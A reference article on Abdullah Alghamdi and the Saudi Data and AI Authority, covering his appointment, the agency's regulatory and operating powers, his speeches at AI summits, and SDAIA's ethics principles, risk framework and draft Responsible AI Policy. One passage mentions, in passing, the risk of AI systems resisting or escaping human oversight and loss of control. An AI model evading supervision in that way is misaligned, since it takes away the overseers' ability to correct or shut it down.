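# Abdullah Alghamdi at the Saudi Data and AI Authority: office, public statements and part in AI policy

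## Alghamdi's appointment and the powers of the office

Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, a Saudi professor of software engineering, has been president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) since October 2019. SDAIA is a state agency that writes rules on how public bodies and companies may handle data, stores the government's data, and runs digital services such as the national login. Its president therefore helps make AI policy and operate many of the systems that policy covers.

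The name also appears as Al-Ghamdi in English-language reports. Alghamdi is a different person from Abdullah Alswaha, the minister of communications and information technology, who speaks for Saudi Arabia on AI abroad at least as often as Alghamdi does.

Alghamdi still held the post on 1 October 2026, when the daily Al-Madina printed a report from the Saudi Press Agency (SPA), the state news agency, in which he praised, as president of SDAIA, a speech by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman to the Shura Council, the kingdom's consultative assembly. King Salman had reconstituted the Cabinet on 13 August and kept every minister, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026), but that does not show whether Alghamdi kept his post, because he has the rank of minister without heading a ministry.

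### Career before SDAIA

Alghamdi earned a bachelor's degree in information systems from King Saud University in Riyadh in 1991, then a master's (1993) and a doctorate (1997) from the University of Sheffield in England. The two fullest biographies agree on the Sheffield dates but differ on the subject of the doctorate. Arab News' *Abdullah bin Sharaf Al-Ghamdi, head of the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority* (2019) lists software engineering, while *HE Prof Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi*, a profile from the American technology research firm Constellation Research, lists computer science. He did postdoctoral study at the University of Ottawa in 2004 or 2005.

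Back at King Saud University he founded the software engineering department, the first in the kingdom, and became a full professor in 2011. Arab News describes him as the first Saudi professor in the field.

Until 2010 Alghamdi was a consultant to BAE Systems, the British arms manufacturer, on C4I (command, control, communications, computers and intelligence), roughly the networks through which military commanders receive information and send orders. Arab News places this work before his teaching career but reports in the same profile that he started at the university as a teaching assistant, so the two probably overlapped. He founded a research centre for C4I systems and another for AI, and held consulting or executive posts at IBM and GeoSurvey.

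Constellation Research also credits Alghamdi with leading the founding of the Saudi Federation for Cybersecurity, Programming and Drones, the establishment of SDAIA and the writing of its national strategy. The profile reads like an official biography, and saying he "led" these projects gives him generous credit, since several ministries and the royal court were also involved. Neither biography lists any work on AI law or AI ethics from before 2019. He came to the job as an engineer and an administrator of large technical projects.

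### The royal orders of 2019

King Salman created SDAIA on 30 August 2019 (29/12/1440 AH), in a large batch of orders that also set up a ministry of industry and installed a new head of the royal court. Amlak's *Royal Decrees* (2019) contains an English translation of the texts. Under Royal Order A/471, SDAIA answers directly to the prime minister and has a board under the deputy prime minister. The prime minister chooses the board's other members. The king also founded the National Center for Artificial Intelligence and the National Data Management Office within SDAIA, and moved the existing National Information Center (NIC), the state's data centre, into it.

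The same day, the king appointed Alghamdi to a lower post, director of the NIC, by Royal Order A/482. The appointment was at the "excellent" rank, a senior civil service grade below minister.

That post mattered more than its rank suggests. The NIC was the only one of SDAIA's three component bodies that already existed, and under A/471 it kept all its powers while the rest were being set up. The king also gave the Cabinet's committee of experts ninety days to draw up SDAIA's organisation "in coordination with the National Information Center". Alghamdi had therefore just taken over the official body with a formal say in SDAIA's design. There is no record of how much of the design was his own work, but his post put him in a position to influence it.

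King Salman made the second appointment within the ninety days, naming Alghamdi head of SDAIA at the rank of minister on 23 October 2019, less than eight weeks after the first. The Bahraini news site GDN Online reported that the same set of orders appointed a new foreign minister and a new transport minister, made Saleh Al-Othaim SDAIA's vice-president, put Tareq Al-Enazi in charge of the data management office, and named Esam Al-Wagait to succeed Alghamdi at the NIC. *Board of Directors*, a government web page from the National Center for Government Resources Systems, also lists Al-Wagait as NIC director.

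### What SDAIA regulates and what it runs

SDAIA defines its remit broadly in *الإطار الوطني للمعايير المهنية للبيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي*, its national framework of professional standards for data and AI work. The framework describes the authority as the competent body for data and AI and the national reference on regulating, developing and handling them, with "original" jurisdiction over operations, research and innovation in the sector.

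Tomorrow.City's *SDAIA national reference in the field of data and AI* uses "organization" in its English version of the same statement, where the Arabic has *tanzim*. That word can also mean regulation, so English readers can easily miss that SDAIA is claiming a regulator's role. "Original" jurisdiction is best read as a claim to come first in the field, and other parts of the state also work in it.

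The three component bodies divide the work. The National Data Management Office writes data policy and checks that government bodies comply with it. The NIC operates the government's cloud services. It is also the only body with the right to store government data, according to *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025), an entry in Saudipedia, the Saudi government's online encyclopedia. The National Center for Artificial Intelligence is the part devoted to AI.

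The NIC, by far the oldest of these, dates from 1979 and began as part of the Interior Ministry, so the new authority inherited four decades of state record-keeping.

SDAIA's early rules were about data more than about AI models. In September 2020 it adopted five policies:

- a classification scheme that sorts government data into top secret, secret, restricted and public
- a policy on protecting personal data
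- a policy on sharing data between public bodies, meant to cut down on duplicate and conflicting sources
- a freedom of information policy, on access to what government bodies hold
- an open data policy

The Personal Data Protection Law, the Saudi privacy statute, extends SDAIA's reach to private companies. The OECD's database of AI policies lists SDAIA as the organisation responsible for *The implementing regulation of the Personal Data Protection Law* (2025).

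The operating side of SDAIA's work is at least as large. According to Saudipedia, its government cloud, Deem, hosts more than 149 government data centres and serves forty government entities. A national data bank brings together over 150 government datasets. SDAIA launched Nafath, the single login for national services, and during the COVID-19 pandemic it launched the Tawakkalna and Tabaud apps and a secure video system for government meetings. It also ran the video links for the virtual G20 leaders' summit that Saudi Arabia chaired in 2020.

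SDAIA therefore sets the terms on which ministries classify and share data, checks their compliance, and keeps the data. Because it runs the cloud, it can build a rule into the system instead of waiting for forty entities to follow a circular. But this also leaves SDAIA supervising an area in which it is the largest operator, and the 2019 order provided no outside check on it other than the board and the prime minister.

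### What the president can decide

GDN Online's report of the October 2019 order calls Alghamdi the "chairman" of SDAIA, a translation of the Arabic title *ra'is*, which can mean president, chairman or head. GDN Online also uses "chairman" for the head of the data management office. SDAIA itself uses "president" in English, as does *H.E. Mr. Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi*, a biography from the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations forum on internet policy.

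Mohammed bin Salman chairs SDAIA's board. He held the post by October 2020, when SDAIA's national strategy document, *الاستراتيجية الوطنية للبيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي* (2020), listed him as crown prince, deputy prime minister and chairman of the board, and King Salman as prime minister. The crown prince has since become prime minister and kept the chair. The Saudi daily Okaz gives him both titles in its report on the Cabinet's decision to name 2026 the Year of AI. In 2019 SDAIA answered to one man and had a board chaired by another, but the crown prince now fills both roles. Alghamdi has no minister between himself and the head of government, which is a real advantage for an agency chief, but if the chairman rejects a proposal, Alghamdi could take it only to the king.

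The other seats went to senior people with interests of their own in data. Ajel's *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management* (2019) lists the first board:

| Security posts | Economic and technical posts |
|---|---|
| Minister of interior | Minister of commerce and investment |
| National security adviser | Minister of finance |
| Head of general intelligence | Minister of communications and information technology |
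| Head of state security | Minister of economy and planning |

The security services and the officials who direct them held four of the eight seats. The minister of interior, whose ministry had once run the NIC, held one of the four.

King Salman's orders of August 2019 left the president's own powers to be set by later organisational arrangements. The best available evidence of those powers is who has made which decisions since, and most of the formal decisions were made above Alghamdi's level. According to Okaz, the board approved the general rules that SDAIA adopted in January 2026 on the "secondary use" of data, meaning use for purposes other than the one for which it was first collected.

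The king, not the president, picks the senior team. In 2019 he named the vice-president and the heads of two component bodies. In May 2024 royal decrees again filled two of those posts, making Sami Muqeem vice-president and Al-Rabdi bin Fahd Al-Rabdi head of the data management office, according to Arab News.

Larger matters go to the Cabinet. The Cabinet declared the Year of AI, and in August 2026 it approved the statute of the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE), a Riyadh centre under UNESCO's auspices. Alghamdi's public role in both cases was to thank the king and the crown prince and explain why the decision was a good one, as Okaz reported of the ICAIRE statute.

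The president may still shape policy as well as carry out orders. Statements of thanks are protocol in Saudi government and are not evidence of who proposed or drafted a measure. SDAIA may have written the text of measures that the Cabinet approved. The board members also have ministries and intelligence services to run, while Alghamdi has a full-time staff working on data and AI. In most organisations with this structure, the chief executive decides what reaches the board and in what form. This is probably true of SDAIA too, though no public document confirms it.

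The decisions Alghamdi can most plausibly make alone concern SDAIA's day-to-day work: what its staff build first, how its systems run, which drafts it submits, and what it tells the public. Binding rules, senior appointments and national programmes need someone else's signature.

### The communications ministry and other players

Alghamdi also shares AI policy work with Alswaha's ministry, and Alswaha ranked above him in the delegation that Saudi Arabia sent to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The dialogue was a meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society groups. *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue* (2026), an announcement from the communications ministry (MCIT), lists Alswaha as head of the delegation and Alghamdi as a member. The delegation also included the Saudi ambassador to the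 UN in Geneva, representatives of the Saudi Human Rights Commission, and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, who sits on both the Shura Council and the UN's advisory body on AI.

Alswaha, the communications minister, led the delegation even though the subject was AI governance, which falls within the remit that SDAIA claims. Protocol may explain this, since he sits in the Cabinet and the ministry described the group as a ministerial delegation. But the choice also fits the 2019 structure, which gave the communications minister a seat on the board that oversees SDAIA.

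Alghamdi met Khaled El-Enany, the director general of UNESCO, in Geneva to discuss cooperation on AI and on ethical policies for it, according to Arab News' *Saudi, UNESCO officials discuss AI cooperation* (2026).

Alswaha's other trips that summer concerned investment and hardware. In mid-July he went to South Korea with Haytham Al-Ohali, governor of the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, to meet ministers and the heads of investment and technology firms, as Arab News' *Saudi tech minister discusses AI, investment partnerships in South Korea* (2026) reported. The ministry has also publicised his meetings in Seattle with the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and a visit to Silicon Valley about AI infrastructure and semiconductors.

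Roughly, Alswaha seems to handle foreign technology companies, chips and data centre investment, and to lead in meetings between governments, while Alghamdi is responsible for the state's own data and systems, the rules on their use, and the partnerships on ethics. Their roles overlap. Digital government services were also on the agenda in South Korea, although SDAIA runs several of the main ones in Saudi Arabia, and both men sit on the board of King Saud University, where Alghamdi once taught.

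The commercial side is even more divided. According to Constellation Research, Alghamdi became chairman of the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, which gave him a role in business in addition to his job as a regulator. But HUMAIN, the AI company launched in 2025, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and is outside SDAIA.

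## Speeches on AI risk, ethics and international rules

Alghamdi can speak in public without anyone else's formal approval, and since 2023 he has spoken at the international AI summits in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. He has fairly consistently said that governments should manage the risks of AI through laws and agreed principles, which each country should adapt to its own circumstances. His warnings have become more specific. In 2023 he referred to the risks of advanced AI in general, and by September 2026 he was warning about people handing important decisions to AI systems without enough oversight.

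Most of these speeches survive only as SPA summaries, which newspapers reprint or shorten. A summary of a few hundred words can easily omit an argument, so Alghamdi may have discussed risks that the reports leave out. The summaries are better evidence of what the Saudi state wanted to publicise than of everything he said. Some occasions are even less well documented. The Internet Governance Forum met in Riyadh in December 2024, but its page on Alghamdi contains only a short biography. Arab News gave the topics of his July 2026 meeting in Geneva with UNESCO's director general but none of the arguments.

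### Frontier risk at Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to discuss frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Alghamdi told the summit that countries needed a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and should work together, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia affirms commitment to AI for humanity* (2023). The newspaper did not report that he named a specific danger or proposed any measures for governments to take against one.

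Alghamdi expected AI to change societies, economies and institutions, and possibly the whole approach to learning, and he encouraged experiments with tools to cope with those changes. In a session on sharing the benefits of AI, he announced a Saudi screening system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, with an accuracy of up to 92%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many sick patients the system missed, because a test given mostly to healthy people can be right most of the time and still miss many who have the disease.

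A call for shared understanding commits a government to little, since it implies no view on how large the risk is. Alghamdi accepted that frontier models raise risks which governments should study together, but that was the subject of the summit, and it would have been strange for a delegate to deny it.

### Legal frameworks in Seoul, May 2024

Alghamdi was more concrete at the next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. He asked for effective governance, strong regulatory frameworks and international cooperation to overcome the risks of AI, according to Arab News' *SDAIA chief calls for strong legal frameworks to mitigate AI risks* (2024). He expected models to become more efficient and handle a wider range of tasks.

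Much of what Alghamdi said concerned open-source AI, which developers publish for others to use and modify. He argued that it gives individual developers the same advanced tools as large companies, speeds up progress through collaboration, and makes the technology more transparent. He also said it puts privacy at risk, because open databases can expose information about individuals. To address this, he proposed strict data protection law combined with technical safeguards.

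SDAIA already deals with privacy because it supervises the Saudi privacy law, but open models raise other problems too. Once a developer has published a model, other people can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take back the copies. Data protection law does little to prevent misuse of these models, since someone who uses one to write malicious software may not use any personal data. Arab News did not report any remarks by Alghamdi on this kind of misuse.

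He also wanted data protection laws to follow a global standard, with local regulations adapting to "specific cultural and economic contexts". These aims are in tension, because a common standard helps data move across borders only as far as the local versions agree. How much it helps therefore depends on which parts countries may change, which Alghamdi did not specify in the remarks that Arab News quoted.

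### Saudi governance as a model in Paris, February 2025

On 10 February 2025 Alghamdi spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, in a session with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau. He described Saudi Arabia's approach as a pioneering regional and global model for AI governance, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage* (2025).

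He supported this partly by noting that Saudi Arabia had published 65 AI-related policies on the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, third after the United States and Britain. This shows that the Saudi government has been active and has reported its activity, but in such a tally a training scheme counts as much as a binding law. He also mentioned a new Arabic-language observatory for AI policies and incidents in the Middle East. That could be more useful than another set of principles, because a public record of incidents would let outsiders see where AI systems had caused harm.

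At a technology summit in Oman, Alghamdi also cited four world rankings for Saudi Arabia: first for the empowerment of women in AI, second for public awareness, third for growth in jobs and fourth for the development of leading models. In the remarks quoted in Leaders MENA's *SDAIA President Showcases AI Progress at OMREN Technology Summit*, he does not name the index or indexes behind these rankings.

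His case for Saudi Arabia as a convener of Muslim countries is stronger. SDAIA hosted a consultation for the UN's advisory body on AI with representatives from more than 53 Islamic countries, a meeting few other governments could plausibly have called. This work led to the Riyadh Charter for AI Ethics in the Islamic World, launched in September 2024. Alghamdi said the charter reflected AI's effect on two billion Muslims. He has also cited ICAIRE as evidence of Saudi leadership, in Paris and in an earlier speech covered in Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA President*.

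Alghamdi said in Paris that without diverse perspectives in policymaking, AI could worsen inequality, reinforce bias and favour certain groups. He said governments, businesses, civil society and underrepresented communities should therefore all help shape it.

SDAIA is a weak example of this. Its first board consisted entirely of ministers and security officials, with no seat for a company, a civil society group or an independent expert. SDAIA could still consult such people before it writes its rules, and the Riyadh consultation shows that it can bring foreign governments together. But a country that copied the Saudi model would adopt a system in which officials make the decisions and others are, at most, consulted.

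None of the reports on Alghamdi's speeches at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits mentions whether Saudi Arabia signed the summit's declaration, so they are evidence of his position but not of what the kingdom agreed to.

### The Global AI Summit and its postponement

Alghamdi can speak at SDAIA's own conference, the Global AI Summit, without having to follow another government's agenda. SDAIA held the summit in Riyadh in 2020, 2022 and 2024.

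In 2024 Alghamdi said that discussions at the first summit, in Riyadh, had led to the creation of the UN-affiliated advisory body on AI, according to a wire report carried by Zawya and based on SPA. The discussions may have helped, but the report does not explain how they led to the UN's decision. In Paris he made the more modest point that Saudi Arabia had held the summit before the latest breakthroughs in AI.

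The second Global AI Summit, in September 2022, drew more than 15,000 participants and had 200 speakers from over 90 countries, according to Sovereign Group's *Global AI Summit wraps up in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia*. Saudi Arabia unveiled SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles there. Member states of the Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body, also signed a declaration on using AI for the benefit of people and countries. Sovereign Group quotes the closing remarks of Al-Wagait, Alghamdi's successor at the NIC, but does not quote Alghamdi.

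In his opening speech in September 2024, Alghamdi acknowledged that generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, had created ethical problems, including forgery, and he called for action on AI-generated information. He also described a global competition for AI talent. He said AI should extend human abilities, not replace them. The following month, at a forum on corporate social responsibility, he said he saw "huge potential" in combining AI with social responsibility, according to Arab News' *Saudi AI chief highlights ethical innovations at Riyadh CSR forum* (2024).

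In the 2024 speech, Alghamdi also cited two achievements in areas where AI mistakes matter. The Ministry of Justice was using SDAIA's speech-to-text system to transcribe court sessions, and a medical system had contributed to the early diagnosis of 846 potential patients in a year. A judge may rely on a court transcript, and an error could change what a witness appears to have said. Zawya's report does not cover how people check either system's output.

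SDAIA originally planned the fourth Global AI Summit for 15 to 17 September 2026. Okaz reported that when SDAIA announced those dates, Alghamdi said the summit came at an exceptional time because data and AI technologies were advancing ever faster. On 6 August 2026 SDAIA moved the event to 7 to 9 September 2027. The official reason was a joint request from the summit's international partners, who wanted more consultation on the programme "in light of the rapid global developments in AI", according to Arab News' *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* (2026).

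The delay was attributed to the speed of AI, which had earlier been a reason to hold the summit. The explanation may well be true, since a programme written early in 2026 could have looked dated by September. But the partners will have the same problem in 2027, and a full year is a long delay if the only task is to revise an agenda. SDAIA did not name the partners. It hosted the UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September, which covered all three of the summit's original dates, so it was clearly able to run an international meeting that week.

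### The UNESCO forum in Riyadh, September 2026

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had held the forum three times before, in the Czech Republic, Slovenia and Thailand. Albasrawi (2026) reports in *UNESCO's Ethics of AI forum opens in Riyadh* that Saudi Arabia was the first Arab country to host it. SDAIA organised the Riyadh forum with UNESCO and ICAIRE.

Reports of the event's size vary. According to a 2026 headline in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, *194 دولة تجتمع في الرياض لتحويل مبادئ الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى سياسات*, 194 countries were meeting in Riyadh. Alghamdi gave lower figures, with representatives of 124 UNESCO member states invited and about sixty ministers and heads of delegation at the closed ministerial session on 14 September. He also said that about 16,500 people had registered, against an expected 1,200. SPA's account of the next day's opening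 ceremony put participation at 1,200, so the larger number is probably a better measure of interest than of attendance.

#### The warning about decisions without oversight

Alghamdi gave his clearest statement on risk at a press briefing on 14 September. This account comes from a bylined report by two Al-Eqtisadiah journalists, not an SPA summary. He told reporters that AI systems can increasingly process huge amounts of data and make decisions with a speed and efficiency that people would struggle to match. He said this could create serious risks if it continued without suitable frameworks and people assigned consequential decisions to AI without sufficient oversight and controls. He added that the aim was not to slow innovation but to match it with governance that preserves the human role.

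Alghamdi said SDAIA's ethics principles should apply throughout the life of a system, from design and development to use. Oversight is much harder to add at the end. If engineers build a system that gives no reasons for its output, the official who later has to approve its decisions has little to examine.

Alghamdi did not resolve one difficulty with this warning, at least in the published account. The speed that makes these systems attractive also makes them hard to oversee. If a system makes thousands of decisions in the time a person needs to review one, the operator has to slow it down, check only a sample, or use another automated system to do the checking. Slowing it down gives up some of the benefit, sampling lets some errors through, and an automated checker needs oversight too. "Sufficient oversight" could mean any of these, and they offer very different levels of protection to someone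 waiting for a decision on a benefit claim or medical scan.

#### The developers' call for a slowdown

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI models in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Al-Eqtisadiah's account of the briefing does not mention them, and there is no evidence that Alghamdi was responding to them.

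The developers were also talking about how fast companies build more capable models, while Alghamdi was talking mainly about how institutions use them. A person could want both slower development in the laboratories and better controls in ministries. Alghamdi has far more influence over the controls, since SDAIA runs government systems in Saudi Arabia and has no authority over American companies' research.

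They do conflict on whether governance can catch up while development continues at full speed. In Alghamdi's favour, a ministry can require a human signature on certain decisions regardless of what laboratories release, and a slowdown would not fix a badly supervised system already in use. But rules take time. By his own chronology, Saudi Arabia launched its ethics principles in 2022 and its national framework for managing AI risk in 2026, and models changed enormously in between. If each new framework takes that long, officials will keep writing rules for systems that people have stopped using. Alghamdi did not explain how they could work faster.

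#### Common principles, national policies

Alghamdi addressed the opening ceremony on 15 September. He said countries should base AI governance on common principles but tailor their policies to national priorities and cultural contexts, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). He wanted AI governance to be "inclusive, accountable and people centered".

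Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, also relayed SPA's account in Arabic, with a different emphasis. In that version, the SDAIA president said that concerns about the accelerating development of advanced AI required countries to build on UNESCO's principles and put them into practice. He said this would require enforceable policies, effective tools for managing risk, and institutions able to apply them. Al-Yaum, a Saudi daily, used the same remark in its headline. The English headline of Hassan (2026), *'Turn shared principles into action,' Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*, featured his appeal for action. Xinhua's English report omits his remark about the pace of development, and its Arabic report omits the one about national priorities, so each gives only part of his argument.

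Alghamdi was asking for common principles, national policies that carry them out, and enough institutional capacity to make the policies work. This extends what he said in Seoul about data protection to AI as a whole. There is a good case for this approach because countries have different courts, languages and administrative resources. A rule written for a state with hundreds of specialist inspectors would achieve little in a state with none.

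But governments can also use "cultural context" to avoid commitments they have agreed to. Two governments might both endorse privacy or human oversight, then cite their own priorities to justify policies that protect people to very different degrees. To work, the approach needs a minimum standard for all countries and someone outside the government who can check compliance. Alghamdi asked for enforceable policies, which many speakers on AI ethics do not, but the reports do not specify who would enforce them against a state.

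### Risks that the speeches leave out

The published accounts contain little or nothing on loss of control, where people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Alghamdi's warning of 14 September comes closest, but it is about people who delegate too much, not systems that resist or evade supervision. The omission is noticeable because others at the forum went further. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's International Telecommunication Union, spoke at the opening ceremony about growing concern over AI safety and control of AI's increasing capabilities. Al-Eqtisadiah had introduced the forum with warnings that advanced systems might in future escape traditional oversight.

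Alghamdi's reported remarks cover only some kinds of AI misuse. He raised forgery in 2024 and has discussed data security. The reports include nothing on AI-assisted cyberattacks or AI help with building weapons, although governments discuss both as frontier risks.

The most important gap is state surveillance, the risk closest to Alghamdi's own work. SDAIA stores government data and runs the national login, and security officials held half the seats on its first board. In Seoul, he proposed strict laws to protect individuals' privacy, but the report of his speech has nothing on limits to what a government may do with data it already holds. An official in his position would find it awkward to raise the subject at an international summit, and SPA would be unlikely to publicise it if he did.

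Some of the change between 2023 and 2026 may reflect the venues. Alghamdi talked about frontier risk at a summit on AI safety, and about putting principles into practice at a UNESCO forum on that theme. In New Delhi in February 2026, he concentrated on AI as a trusted national capability, according to Arab News' *SDAIA president says Saudi Arabia is building an integrated AI ecosystem* (2026). His warning about consequential decisions is better evidence of a change in his thinking, because he described how the harm would come about and applied the warning to the kind of system his own agency builds.

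## How SDAIA turns principles into rules and programmes

At the UNESCO forum in September 2026, Alghamdi asked governments for enforceable AI policies. Most of SDAIA's own AI rules are not yet enforceable. Its ethics principles and 2026 risk framework are guidance, and a policy that would let it stop a dangerous AI system was still a draft at the time of the forum. The privacy law that SDAIA supervises carries fines, but it covers personal data, not AI as such.

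### Targets in the 2020 strategy

SDAIA published the National Strategy for Data and AI in October 2020, with targets for 2030. Saudi Arabia was to rank among the top 15 countries in AI, have more than 20,000 data and AI specialists, attract about 75 billion riyals ($20 billion) in investment, and have over 300 start-ups in the field.

Saudi Arabia has already reached the ranking target on one measure, the Global AI Index, in which the British company Tortoise Media placed it 14th in September 2024. A year earlier, the same index had ranked it first for government strategy but only 31st overall, so a country can score well for its plans before it has achieved much.

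Progress on investment is harder to judge. SDAIA's spokesman, Saeed Al-Shahrani, said in September 2026 that government spending on AI had risen by about 56% between 2023 and 2024, and he referred questions about corporate investment to the companies. A growth rate is not enough to work out how much of the 75 billion riyals has arrived.

In September 2024 Alghamdi presented a review of 2019 to 2023 that covered regulation, investment, infrastructure, data, talent, research and adoption, according to Arab News' *Saudi AI authority reports Kingdom's major advancements ahead of global summit* (2024). At a briefing two years later, he said the strategy was meant to match global trends to national priorities and bring together government bodies, companies and specialist institutions. Al-Eqtisadiah's account of that briefing has no figures for the 2030 targets.

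### The seven AI Ethics Principles

SDAIA opened a public consultation on its draft principles on 17 August 2022, according to DataGuidance's *Saudi Arabia*, and unveiled them at its summit the next month. The final text followed in September 2023. SDAIA labels it the "first version" in Arabic, but some lawyers call it version 2.0, so it is easy to mistake one document for two.

SDAIA's own document contains these seven principles:

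- **Integrity and fairness:** developers should prevent or reduce bias and discrimination.
- **Privacy and security:** they should protect personal data and keep intruders out of the system.
- **Humanity:** systems should respect human rights and cultural values and leave people in control of their choices.
- **Social and environmental benefits:** systems should do some good for society without damaging the environment.
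- **Reliability and safety:** they should work as intended, even in unexpected conditions.
- **Transparency and explainability:** people should be able to learn how a system reaches its decisions.
- **Accountability and responsibility:** named people should answer for a system and be able to intervene in it.

Al-Eqtisadiah printed two different lists of the principles on 14 September 2026. Its first report left privacy out of the second principle. Its second report split privacy and security into separate principles, added "respect for customs and beliefs", and dropped reliability and transparency. SDAIA tells designers to consider the kingdom's social and cultural values, but as part of other principles. There is no sign that SDAIA changed its list, since Okaz gave the same seven principles as SDAIA when it reported the risk framework's launch that summer.

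SDAIA divides the life of an AI system into four stages (planning and design, data preparation, building and testing, and deployment and monitoring) and gives instructions for applying its principles at each stage. To meet the fairness principle, a team first identifies who might suffer harm and decides how large a difference in results between groups it will tolerate. It then excludes sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or religious belief, from the model's inputs or justifies including it. The team tests the model against the chosen limit and keeps checking after launch.

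Removing sensitive data is not enough to make a model fair, because a home address can reveal much the same information. Testers also often need to know which group people belong to in order to compare results. The later tests therefore matter more than removing the data.

The document also turns Alghamdi's general concern about oversight into questions a team can answer. Its checklist covers whether the design prevents people from relying too heavily on the system, and whether the organisation has a plan for stopping it when it malfunctions.

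### Risk levels and compliance

SDAIA sorts AI systems into four levels, much as the European Union does in its AI Act:

| Risk | SDAIA's examples or test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Spam filters | No restrictions, but SDAIA recommends following the principles |
| Limited | Technical programs related to function, development and performance | The principles apply |
| High | Systems that put fundamental human rights at risk | Assessments before and after the system's conformity check, plus any relevant legal requirements |
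| Unacceptable | Social scoring, exploitation of children, harmful distortion of behaviour | SDAIA does not permit the system |

The principles cover public bodies, companies, non-profit organisations and individuals who develop or adopt AI. Whether they must comply is less clear. Legalcommunity MENA's *Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles 2.0* treats compliance as compulsory for limited- and high-risk systems and says that SDAIA removed an earlier provision for exceptions. The American law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Saudi Arabia*, describes SDAIA as the regulatory, supervisory and enforcement authority.

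The wording supports the lawyers, but the means of enforcement are weak. In the chapter on compliance, SDAIA offers voluntary registration, help with assessments, and "incentive badges" for organisations that follow the principles well, but sets out no fines. An organisation that ignored the principles would mainly miss out on a badge, unless it also broke another law.

Other regulators could still make the principles binding. SDAIA can work with government bodies to apply them in the sectors those bodies supervise, so a health or financial regulator could make them a condition of a licence. SDAIA also has a legal basis for going further itself, because a December 2019 Cabinet resolution empowers it to set AI policies and standards and to monitor compliance.

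### The instruments of 2026

Abdulrahman Al-Habib, a senior adviser on AI governance at SDAIA, said in September 2026 that Saudi Arabia had developed more than 12 tools for governing AI, as reported in Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). How many of them are binding matters more than the total. Of the three main instruments from 2026, one is finished but voluntary, and SDAIA had put the other two out for comment as drafts.

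#### The AI risk framework

The National AI Risk Management Framework covers every government and private organisation in the kingdom, but SDAIA calls it a guidance reference. The law firm Gowling WLG dates the framework's publication to April 2026 in *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, while SDAIA announced the launch in July. *Saudi Arabia ICT*, an undated notice from the US International Trade Administration, describes a version with "compliance requirements" for developers, probably an earlier draft. If so, SDAIA may have softened the framework before releasing it.

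An organisation using the framework first describes its system, including how much the system does without human involvement. It then identifies the risks, scores them, decides how to treat them, and monitors the results. Gowling WLG lists these steps as five phases, while Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks* lists four because it combines identification with scoring.

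Gowling WLG's summary includes several risks missing from the published accounts of Alghamdi's speeches, including AI-assisted cyberattacks, spying, loss of human control, and systems that do things their makers did not intend. SDAIA's staff have evidently considered more dangers than its president usually discusses in public.

The scoring works by multiplication:

risk level = likelihood × impact

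Each factor runs from 1 to 4. A likelihood of 1 means less than a 1% chance per year, and 4 means at least 50%. An impact of 4 means a catastrophe, such as a threat to public safety or a large leak of sensitive data. Products of 1 or 2 are low, 3 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high, and 16 catastrophic.

This formula is easy to use, but it can rank risks badly. A catastrophic failure with a 0.5% annual chance and a minor fault that is almost certain to happen both score 4, which counts as "medium". A catastrophic failure with a 40% annual chance scores 12, which is only "high". The formula also has no separate term for uncertainty about how a model will behave, although SDAIA includes that uncertainty in its definition of risk. An organisation would do better to examine every potentially catastrophic failure separately, whatever its score.

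In SDAIA's worked example, a government agency uses a language model to draft internal reports. A person reviews everything, and the model handles no sensitive information. The agency finds eight risks and scores them all as medium. The example shows how to fill in the forms, but an AI system that helps decide benefit claims would test the method much better.

SDAIA has begun to promote the framework, which it presented to more than 150 specialists from 45 public and private organisations, according to Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Showcases National AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

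#### The draft Responsible AI Policy

The draft Responsible AI Policy would change SDAIA's position far more. SDAIA consulted on it from 3 April to 3 May 2026. It covers government bodies, companies, non-profits and individuals that develop, use or publish AI applications in Saudi Arabia.

The draft would ban the release of "critical-risk" systems. Developers could release high-risk systems only after SDAIA accepted their safety reports and technical test results, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026). SDAIA would also keep a public register of systems by risk level, respond to incident reports, and run a sandbox where developers could test systems under supervision. It could order the suspension of critical- or high-risk systems and act against providers that broke the rules. Compliance would become mandatory in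 stages, starting with large companies and high-risk sectors.

Digital Policy Alert also reported that developers would have to put watermarks in all AI outputs and build in features that help users understand a system's decisions. The watermark rule would be hard to enforce for text, because rewording can remove a statistical mark. Explanations are also difficult, since a large model can produce a plausible reason for an answer that does not match how it reached that answer.

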